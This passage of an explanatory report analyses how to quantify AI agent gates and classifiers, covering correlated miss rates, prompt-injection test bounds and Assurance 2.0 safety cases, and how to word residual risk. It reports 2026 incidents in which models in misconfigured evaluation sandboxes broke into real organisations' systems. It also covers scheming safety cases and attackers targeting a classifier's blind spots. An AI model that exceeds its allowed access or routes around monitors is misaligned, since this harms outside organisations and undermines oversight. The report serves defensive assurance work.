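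Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the chances that each layer misses a particular harmful action. These chances vary from one action to another, and averaging over all harmful actions gives

average of *m*₁*m*₂ = (average of *m*₁) × (average of *m*₂) + covariance of *m*₁ and *m*₂

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates leaves out the covariance, which is positive when actions that are hard for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other.

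Suppose two layers each miss 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones, and one harmful action in ten is a hard case. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful actions overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). Multiplying those two rates gives a 1% chance that both layers miss a harmful action. But if their misses are independent only within each group, both will miss 0.04% of the easy cases and 67% of the hard ones, which comes to 6.8% overall. A safety case that claimed 1% would understate the number of harmful actions getting through by a factor of almost seven.

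Two layers let fewer harmful actions through when they miss different ones. If one gate checks the wording of a command and another restricts which files any process can open, confusing wording doesn't make the command harder for the second gate to stop. Two language models that read the same transcript are much more likely to make the same mistakes. The only way to measure this overlap is to run both layers on the same harmful actions and count how many get past both, which Anthropic's study makes possible.

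### What zero failures can show

Sometimes a test finds no misses. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

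(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If the true rate were higher than this upper bound, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. When the number of attempts, *n*, is more than about 30, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, often called the rule of three. With *n* = 720, the bound is about 0.4%.

But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because they use the same attack on the same task, and a model that resists the attack once will probably resist it again. If the runs of each scenario always turned out alike, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the upper bound would be about 4.1%. The right figure lies between this and the bound that counts every run separately, and a cautious author would use 4.1%. Ji and colleagues dealt with the same problem by grouping all the actions from one request when they calculated their interval.

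Zero successes also don't show how much the gate contributed. With auto mode switched off and no other safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce no successes about half the time even without a gate. The test measured the agent and its gate together, so its result is not a miss rate for the classifier.

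### Actions chosen because the gate will miss them

The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios. The testers developed those attacks against an older Claude model that was not part of the comparison. An attacker who studies the current system, or a model that works against its overseers, won't choose actions at random from a test set.

A miss rate is an average. If a share *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of the harmful actions in a test is of kind *i*, and the gate misses a share *m*<sub>*i*</sub> of that kind, the overall miss rate is the sum of all the *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*m*<sub>*i*</sub>. Ordinary traffic determines the weights, but an opponent can put all the weight on the kind with the highest *m*<sub>*i*</sub>. Suppose a gate catches everything except one kind of action, which makes up 1% of the harmful actions in ordinary traffic. Its measured miss rate is 1%, but an opponent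 who takes only actions of that kind gets through every time.

Anthropic had outside testers attack its classifier, strengthened it, and had them test it again, partly with new attacks. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier did improve, but the next attacker will look for what the strengthened version still misses. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the testers designed the attacks to find the classifier's failures.

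An attacker or a hostile model could get actions that should be blocked through more often than the miss rate from real traffic suggests. Operating-system restrictions are less vulnerable to this problem. If the sandbox works as designed, it stops every process from writing outside the project folder, regardless of who chose the action or why.

### From a miss rate to harmful actions per year

Like a count of uncovered actions, a miss rate leaves out how often the agent attempts something harmful. The expected number of harmful actions that run in a year is

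*N* × *h* × *m*

where *N* is the number of actions the agent proposes, *h* is the share that are harmful and *m* is the miss rate.

The following figures are invented, apart from the miss rates. A company has 50 programmers, and agents propose 400 actions a day for each of them on 250 working days a year, or 5 million actions a year. The company doesn't know *h*, so it tries three values, each with the published miss rate of 17% and with the two ends of that rate's interval.

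| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful proposals a year | Get through at 9% | Get through at 17% | Get through at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 45 | 85 | 150 |

Uncertainty about the miss rate changes the estimate by a factor of about three, and uncertainty about *h* changes it by a factor of 100, so this company would learn more by finding out how often its agents propose harmful actions than by testing the classifier again. Even if the expected number of misses in a year, λ, is below one, a miss can still occur. If misses occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, which is 57% for λ = 0.85.

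The formula also assumes that every harmful action reaches the gate. If only a share *c* of them does, the expected number becomes

*N* × *h* × (*c* × *m* + 1 − *c*)

In the middle row of the table, where the miss rate is 17%, a gate that checks only 90% of the harmful actions lets through 12.7 a year instead of 8.5. Unchecked actions also raised the 70.3% in the test by Ji and colleagues to 81.0%. OpenAI notes that Codex's reviewing model likewise judges only requests to cross a boundary. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published to illustrate its use inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the rest and denied 7. Its miss rate doesn't cover any harm an agent can do inside the sandbox.

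The company could estimate the number of misses from its log of blocked actions. If staff confirm that *T* blocks were correct, and the miss rate *m* from the test applies to the company's own work, about *T* × *m*/(1 − *m*) harmful actions got through. With a miss rate of 17%, that is roughly one miss for every five correct blocks, so 40 correct blocks suggest about 8 misses. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, staff would have to read through about 20,000 harmless actions in the log to find those 40.

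Checking a random sample of permitted actions is less useful. If staff examined 10,000 of them and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the share that are harmful. With 5 million permitted actions a year, that could still mean up to 1,500 harmful ones.

The company can also reduce *h* by stating the permitted scope in its instructions. With the original requests in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, between 13 and 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with unauthorised changes. When they reran the tasks with the permitted scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. A clear instruction can therefore reduce the harm an agent attempts and help the checker catch more of what remains. The benchmark's instructions were ideal, so a company should measure the effect of its own.

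### Failures too rare to test for

For some harms, even one a year is far too many. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much testing can show about very rare failures. Aircraft makers have to meet a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for some equipment. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer could conclude after watching a system run for a time *t*₀ without a failure, if the observer began with no opinion about its reliability and the failure rate was constant. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

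*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore 1/2, and the chance of ten more such years is 1/11, or about 9%. To be 90% sure of ten years without a failure, the observer would first need to see 90 such years. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

An operator can shorten the wait by watching many agents at once, since 90 deployments provide 90 years of experience in one year, provided they are alike. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to carry a figure over from one environment to another. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the observer needs another long run without failures before trusting the repaired system. Agents and their classifiers change every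 few months. The classifier that produced the 17% in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the one Yang and colleagues tested in November ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and found that its basic message still held. They wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and they rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed number. Faster computers had made much longer tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to the test itself, including whether it correctly detects failures.

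Tests of agents have this problem too. Ji and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The disagreements concerned ambiguous cases and did not affect the main findings. A tester can use a judge this accurate to show that a gate misses most of the unauthorised actions in a benchmark, but not that it misses only one in 10,000, because the judge's own errors would far outnumber the misses.

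An observer who already has good reason to trust a system needs to test it less, but that reason must come from something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing begins. For an agent, the reason might be that the operator has never given it credentials for the production database. The classifier's miss rate then matters only for harms that the company could survive a few times a year.

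## Recording assumptions and what would overturn them

An operator who has never given an agent credentials for the production database can argue, without estimating a miss rate, that the agent won't damage it. But the argument holds only if no program the agent can call has access to the database and no colleague hands over the credentials later to save time. A safety case should record each such condition, the evidence for it and the reasons to doubt it, so that people who rely on the claim can notice when it stops being true.

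Experience with aircraft suggests that these conditions need at least as much attention as the mechanism. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. It attributes the accidents to failures in an earlier step, checking that the requirements cover every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

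### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Whoever writes the safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to convince readers otherwise.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, adds stricter rules for the argument. Each step connects a parent claim to sub-claims that together should logically guarantee it. This usually requires a side-claim explaining why the sub-claims are enough. For example, "the agent cannot leak records by email" and "the agent cannot leak records through the web" establish "the agent cannot leak records" only with the side-claim that there is no other way out. People writing safety cases often leave the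 side-claim out, so nobody checks it.

The method also separates what a test measured from what its author wants to conclude, and the author has to justify the step between them. For example, a test might show that five attempts to connect to unlisted hosts failed at nine o'clock, but the useful claim is that the agent cannot connect to any unlisted host. The author might justify that step by pointing out that the gate's last rule treats all unlisted hosts alike.

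A defeater is a specific reason a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. Anyone can raise one against any part of the case, and the author answers it with an argument and supporting evidence. In a finished case, the author has either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby keep refuted defeaters in the file because a later reviewer may have the same doubt and can see how the author answered it.

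### A small case for a network boundary

Suppose an operator wants to claim that "this agent can reach only these hosts". After some rewriting, the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | From 1 to 14 December 2026, processes in the agent's sandbox can open connections only to hosts on the attached list | The three sub-claims and two assumptions below |
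| Sub-claim | Every connection out of the sandbox passes through the gate | Network settings; a test connection that avoids the gate fails |
| Sub-claim | The gate refuses every host that is not on the list | The rules end by denying everything else; test connections to five unlisted hosts fail |
| Sub-claim | Every run uses the settings that the operator tested | A fingerprint of the settings, taken at the test and again at the start of each run |
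| Assumption | The sandbox and the gate work as designed | None |
| Assumption | The settings describe all of the sandbox's network connections | None |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the settings file, and it changes whenever the file does. The side-claim is that every connection either passes through the gate or doesn't, so the first two sub-claims cover all connections. The third sub-claim extends the result from the time of the test to the time of the run.

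A colleague who tries to break the case might raise four defeaters:

| Defeater | What it challenges | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted host might fetch pages from other hosts for the agent | The original wording, "can reach only" | The operator changes "reach" to "open connections to" | Answered |
| The five test hosts might have been offline | The test of the gate | The tester reaches all five from outside the sandbox at the same time | Answered |
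| A partner company runs the sandbox, and its network might not match the settings it supplied | The assumption about the settings | The tester attempts forbidden connections from inside the partner's sandbox before every run | Answered while the tests continue |
| A flaw in the sandbox software might open another route | The assumption that the software works as designed | The operator installs fixes promptly and watches the traffic, but can't rule this out | Open; a named manager accepts the risk |

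The operator narrowed the claim in response to the first defeater. The claim no longer covers what a permitted host does for the agent, and the scope statement has to include this exclusion.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby cite compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

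log ( *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) )

Suppose the partner states in a letter that the sandbox is sealed. A partner who had misconfigured it without realizing would write almost the same letter. If the chance of receiving such a letter is 95% when the sandbox is sealed and 90% when it is open, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. Now suppose that a test connection always fails if the sandbox is sealed, and fails 2% of the time if it is open, because of a fault in the test. The likelihood ratio for a failed connection is 50. An operator who was 90% sure that the sandbox was sealed would be 90.5% sure after reading the letter, but 99.8% sure after the failed connection. These probabilities are invented, but the letter would be weak evidence under any realistic ones.

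### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Anthropic relied on something like that letter when it tested its models' hacking skills. In these evaluations, a model attacks an invented target inside an environment that should have no internet connection. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reviews 141,006 runs and reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

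In the small case above, the assumption about the partner's network failed. Irregular, an outside company, ran the environments, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew the connection was open until the review. A test from inside the environment would have revealed it in time to call off the evaluation. Anthropic says that measures such as validating every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the run could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

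OpenAI, another Irregular customer, disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also let models reach the public internet during evaluations that should have been isolated. When several companies use one supplier, each may assume that someone else has checked the isolation.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, which dated from January but was discovered in August. It brought the total to seven runs, all in environments built by the same partner. The July review had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found while gathering material for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage of review, and found no other case as severe. A claim to have found every incident assumes, among other things, that the search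 covered every relevant run, and the August discovery showed that assumption to be false about a month after the July review.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models wrote that they thought the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, Anthropic had made a claim about what the models believed when it had measured only what they wrote. A boundary claim is safer if it doesn't depend on how a model will behave when the boundary is open.

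Isolation can also fail when it is supposed to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that this happened in an OpenAI evaluation, so an operator can't dismiss the open defeater about flaws in the sandbox.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Six divided by 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. It is tempting to read this as the chance that the boundary fails in any one run, but the six runs are those in which a model entered somebody's systems. The boundary had also failed in every other run with an open connection, whatever the model did there. The chance of an incident is a product of two chances:

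*P*(incident) = *P*(boundary open) × *P*(incident | boundary open)

Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the July report doesn't give the number in which a connection was actually open. Very different numbers would fit the same six incidents:

| Runs with an open boundary (invented) | Share of all runs | Share of open runs with an incident |
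|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 141,006 | 100% | 0.004% |

In the last row, the boundary never worked, so an operator who took 0.004% as its failure rate would underestimate it by a factor of 23,500.

Runs that share a setup are also not independent trials of the boundary. If 1,000 runs use the same environment, and there is a 1% chance that it was misconfigured, there is a 99% chance that all the runs are sealed and a 1% chance that all are open. If each run instead had its own environment, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, about ten runs would be open, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 23,000. The average number of open runs is ten in both cases, but an operator with one shared environment will almost always see a perfect record, even though a single mistake would open every run.

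To estimate how often boundaries fail, an evaluator would need to count environments rather than runs. The evaluator would need the number of environments that people had configured separately and the number of those that had an open connection. A thousand clean runs in one environment give good evidence about that environment but very little about any other.

### Checks that keep the claim true

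Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration before each evaluation begins. For a boundary claim in general, four checks do most of the work:

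| Check | What it would catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before each run, try to reach a forbidden host and a permitted one from inside the sandbox | An open connection, as in the 2026 incidents | A route that the test doesn't try |
| Record the settings, the software versions and the list in force | A run in a sandbox that differs from the tested one | Equipment that the record leaves out |
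| Repeat the tests after any change to the software, list, tools or supplier | Drift since the last review | A change that nobody reports |
| Give the claim a start date and an expiry date | Old evidence that people still cite | A change before the expiry date |

The attempt to reach a permitted host shows that the test works. If that attempt and the attempt to reach a blocked host both fail, the sandbox's network may be down, and the result is not evidence about the boundary. The run should start only if the test passes, so that an unexpected connection stops the evaluation instead of only being logged.

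How often an operator tests the boundary determines how many runs a mistake can affect. Suppose an operator starts 200 runs a day and tests the boundary once a week. If a change opens the boundary at a random moment, it stays open for three and a half days on average, or about 700 runs. Testing before every run limits the exposure to runs already under way. Those can still be long. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the operator also needs to watch the traffic while the agent works. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly obtains internet access.

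Misconfigurations seem common enough to justify the effort of recording assumptions. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent evaluations inside its own sandboxes and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Anthropic also now advises writing boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the boundary turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the model to misread what it finds.

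Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration management among the minimum requirements for trusting any system, because without it nobody knows which version the evidence is about. An expiry date covers changes that nobody recorded, but some changes should end a claim early. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, a safety case for an AI model allows for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around it, and for a set amount of further training. If developers exceed either allowance, they have to write a new case. For the network boundary, the operator could specify that a new supplier, kernel or kind of tool ends the claim immediately.

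### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who reads the finished case may ask how likely it is to be right, which is a separate question from how safe the system is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. "It will be sunny tomorrow" is a claim about the weather, and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times in 20 is a reason for 95% confidence in that claim. An author can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, "Fewer than one environment in a hundred has an open connection" is easier to support than "no environment has one".

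Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a published template for a safety case, which argues that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. They combined the confidence in each component, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, in two ways:

- Product: overall confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇
- Sum of doubts: overall confidence = 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

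Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower limit that holds even if they aren't. If all seven components have the same confidence, an overall 95% requires about 99.3% in each by either method (0.95<sup>1/7</sup> or 1 − 0.05/7). With 95% confidence in each component, the overall figure would be only about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

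The small network case has three sub-claims and two assumptions. If their doubts are added together, each would need 99% confidence for the case to reach 95% overall. An operator might reach 99% for the gate's rules by testing them, but that figure seems much harder to justify for the assumption that the sandbox software has no flaw a capable model could find.

Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach such high figures, especially for judgements about the future, and expected a full safety case to be harder than their fragment. They proposed producing the estimates with a version of the Delphi method that replaces the usual panel of expert forecasters with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but similar models can all make the same mistake. The researchers found numbers hard to justify but thought that trying to produce them could improve a safety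 case.

They suggest that several arguments for the same claim might raise confidence, though the arguments could share a weakness, just as two gates can miss the same actions. Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on arguments from design. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. "The core doesn't contain enough fissile material" is a much stronger answer than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an agent that needs no network can run on a machine without a network connection, which removes most of the components an author would otherwise have to estimate.

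### What outside reviewers found

Authors tend to believe their own safety cases, and AI developers also have a commercial reason to. Barrett later led an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that severe harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that tests show Gemini lacks at least one of these.

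*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They looked for counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth and found two in ordinary software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a privileged channel passed on a bad change without any stealth, and the ordinary controls did not stop it. An agent with a poor gate could do damage in the same way.

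The reviewers thought that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They tried weighing the evidence with the kind of ratio used above for the partner's letter, but did not publish numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective. The two who did this work still found it a useful way to examine the evidence.

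Many of the gaps the reviewers found were basic. The published case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and safeguards. It covered "internal deployment" but didn't say whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed some defeaters and still judged that the case would hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate the risk those defeaters left. The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case would stay valid, because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities and DeepMind was working to improve some of them. They recommended that such a case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

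The review has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case for a deployment decision or published it only as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. One of them, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind's case as unusually explicit, which is partly why they could find so much to criticise.

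A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject parts of the argument for it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in March 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It called several supporting sub-claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

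The terms of a review affect how much readers can rely on it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees have. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with employee-level access could personally attempt the connection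 that a network boundary is meant to block.

### The charge of false assurance

Some critics think that safety cases do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review, so a bad one can easily pass. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce for rare accidents. In defence of safety cases, they note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, and that an explicit argument gives developers and outsiders something to test for errors.

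Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a sharper version of this criticism of AI developers in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, remove those they can and record who accepts the rest. AI developers tend instead to argue, at the time of release, that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made.

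Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so his objection applies to how AI developers use the method, not to the method itself. The reply is fair, but it defends only safety cases that are done properly, and a critic can answer that commercial pressure will keep producing poor ones.

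Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters to counter both. Defeaters help only if somebody tests the doubts they record. If Anthropic had written "the partner's network might not match its settings" in a table and never tested it, the connection would have stayed open. In a boundary case, a reviewer can check for paper safety by asking for the log of forbidden connections that the operator attempted before the most recent runs.

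## Wording the remaining risk

The manager who approves an agent often reads only a page, or one line on a slide, about what could still go wrong. They seldom read the log of test connections or the table of defeaters. When someone summarizes the test results for them, "the gate blocked all 30 command forms we tested" easily becomes "the gate blocks dangerous commands".

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard that limits a safety case to arguing that a system is safe in "a specific application in a specific operating environment". A statement of the remaining risk needs to specify the application and the environment, along with several other details.

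### The parts of a statement

Suppose an online shop lets an agent pay refunds, and a gate checks each payment. The shop's figures are invented. A full statement has nine parts:

| Part | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| What the gate enforces | No refund above €200, and none to any account except the one that paid for the order |
| Mechanism | A program compares each refund call with the order record and blocks the call if there is no record |
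| Scope | Calls to the agent's refund tool in the web shop |
| Assumptions | The order records are correct, and the agent has no other way to move money |
| Evidence | On 3 December 2026 the gate blocked all 60 forbidden refunds in a test, and a colleague checked the agent's credentials |
| Known to be uncovered | Undeserved refunds of €200 or less to the right customer, at about 2% of refunds or €3,600 a month |
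| Not examined | Several refunds on one order; orders in other currencies |
| Who accepts the risk | The head of customer service, for losses of up to €7,000 a month |
| Until when | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the shop changes its payment provider or gives the agent another tool |

The 2% comes from a sample of 500 of November's 6,000 refunds. Staff re-examined the sample and found ten refunds that the customer did not deserve, averaging €30 each. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%, which is roughly €2,000 to €6,600 a month if the average amount is right.

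The gate can't check whether a customer deserves a refund, but it does limit each mistaken payment to €200. The unexamined items in the table weaken that limit. If the agent can pay five refunds of €200 on the same order, it can pay out €1,000 despite the limit. A reader of the table can spot this and ask for a test, which they probably wouldn't do if they read only that "refunds are capped at €200".

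The head of customer service should have set the €7,000 limit before seeing the estimate, because someone who picks the limit afterwards can make almost any estimate acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before risk analysis. It also leaves acceptance out of its list of mitigations, because accepting a risk does not reduce the harm.

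### Sentences for four mechanisms

Many readers will see only one or two sentences from the statement, so those have to be accurate without the rest. For each kind of gate, the table compares an overclaim with wording the evidence could support. The details are invented, except for the classifier's test results.

| Mechanism | Overclaim | Supportable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-list | The gate blocks dangerous commands. | The gate blocks the 30 command forms on the attached list and permits all other commands. Nobody has estimated how many of those are harmful. |
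| Allow-list | The agent can run only safe commands. | The agent's shell tool runs only the 25 commands on the attached list. Two reviewers judged that none of them, run once, can delete files outside the project folder. They did not review sequences. |
| Sound check | A formal proof guarantees that the agent's scripts are safe. | The checker is designed to pass no script that can change files outside the project folder, and it blocks any script it cannot analyse. It does not check changes inside the folder. |
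| Measured classifier | The classifier stops 83% of harmful actions. | In a test published in March 2026, the classifier permitted about 17% of 52 overeager actions by the developer's own staff's agents (95% interval 9% to 30%). We have not measured it on our own work. |

The deny-list sentence replaces "dangerous commands" with "the 30 command forms on the attached list", because a tester can check 30 forms but nobody can list every dangerous command. It uses the word "forms" because the agent may be able to write the same command another way. It also includes the default, which is to allow any form not on the list. The overclaim leaves this out.

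The allow-list sentence keeps the word "only" but limits it to the agent's shell tool. It replaces "safe" with a specific harm and names the people who made the judgement. If the list included `python` or a command that runs the project's tests, the reviewers could not honestly have made that judgement unless something else restricted what those programs can access.

The sentence about the sound check includes "designed to" for the same reason as with the eBPF verifier. An author with good evidence about the running code could drop the phrase. The part about scripts the checker cannot analyse has to stay, because soundness depends on it.

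The wording for the classifier replaces "stops", which promises future performance, with the past-tense "permitted", which reports a test result. It also narrows "harmful actions" to the 52 actions that the testers used, and the last sentence warns readers that the rate may not apply to them. An operator who expects deliberate attacks should add that someone who looks for the classifier's gaps may get through much more often.

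### Known, estimated and not examined

"Some residual risk remains" can mean that somebody has accepted a gap, that somebody has estimated its size, or that nobody has looked into it. A reader needs to know which. In the shop's table, the undeserved refunds are both estimated and accepted, but repeated refunds on one order are neither. Testing for repeated refunds would give the shop an estimate, and the head of customer service could then accept the risk or ask for a fix. A manager may accept a risk that nobody has estimated, but the statement should then read "accepted without an estimate".

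A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the contractor responsible for most of the aircraft's safety case had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

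A much smaller mistake of the same kind occurred in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how its staff used the model. A single answer matters more in a small sample, and METR also criticised the survey for having one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of "very low" risk based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

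### "No incidents were found"

A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the places searched and the things that the searchers could recognise. Suppose a search covers a share *s* of the relevant records, and reviewers recognise an incident in those records with probability *d*. If *k* incidents occurred, and each was equally likely to be in any record and to escape notice, the chance that the search finds none of them is

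(1 − *s* × *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the shop has logs for only half of its refunds, and its reviewers recognise 80% of the incidents in them, then *s* × *d* is 0.4. If there were three incidents, the search would miss all of them with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. With complete logs and reviewers who recognise 95% of incidents, the chance of missing all three would be about 0.01%. The shop could write "no incidents were found" in both cases, but the second search would be much stronger evidence.

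Incidents may also cluster in the records that a search leaves out. Anthropic's July 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the review. These included which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones.

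The details of a search belong in the same sentence as its result. A retailer could write, "We searched the web shop's refund logs for November for payments above €200 and found none; we did not search the phone shop's logs." A shortened version for a slide can drop adjectives but should keep the description of the search.

### How auditors word a weaker conclusion

Auditors have a standard way to stop readers from mistaking a light check for a thorough one. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, distinguishes two levels of assurance. It covers, for example, checks on a company's emissions figures. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less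 work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material error.

Applied to the shop's gate, the two conclusions might read:

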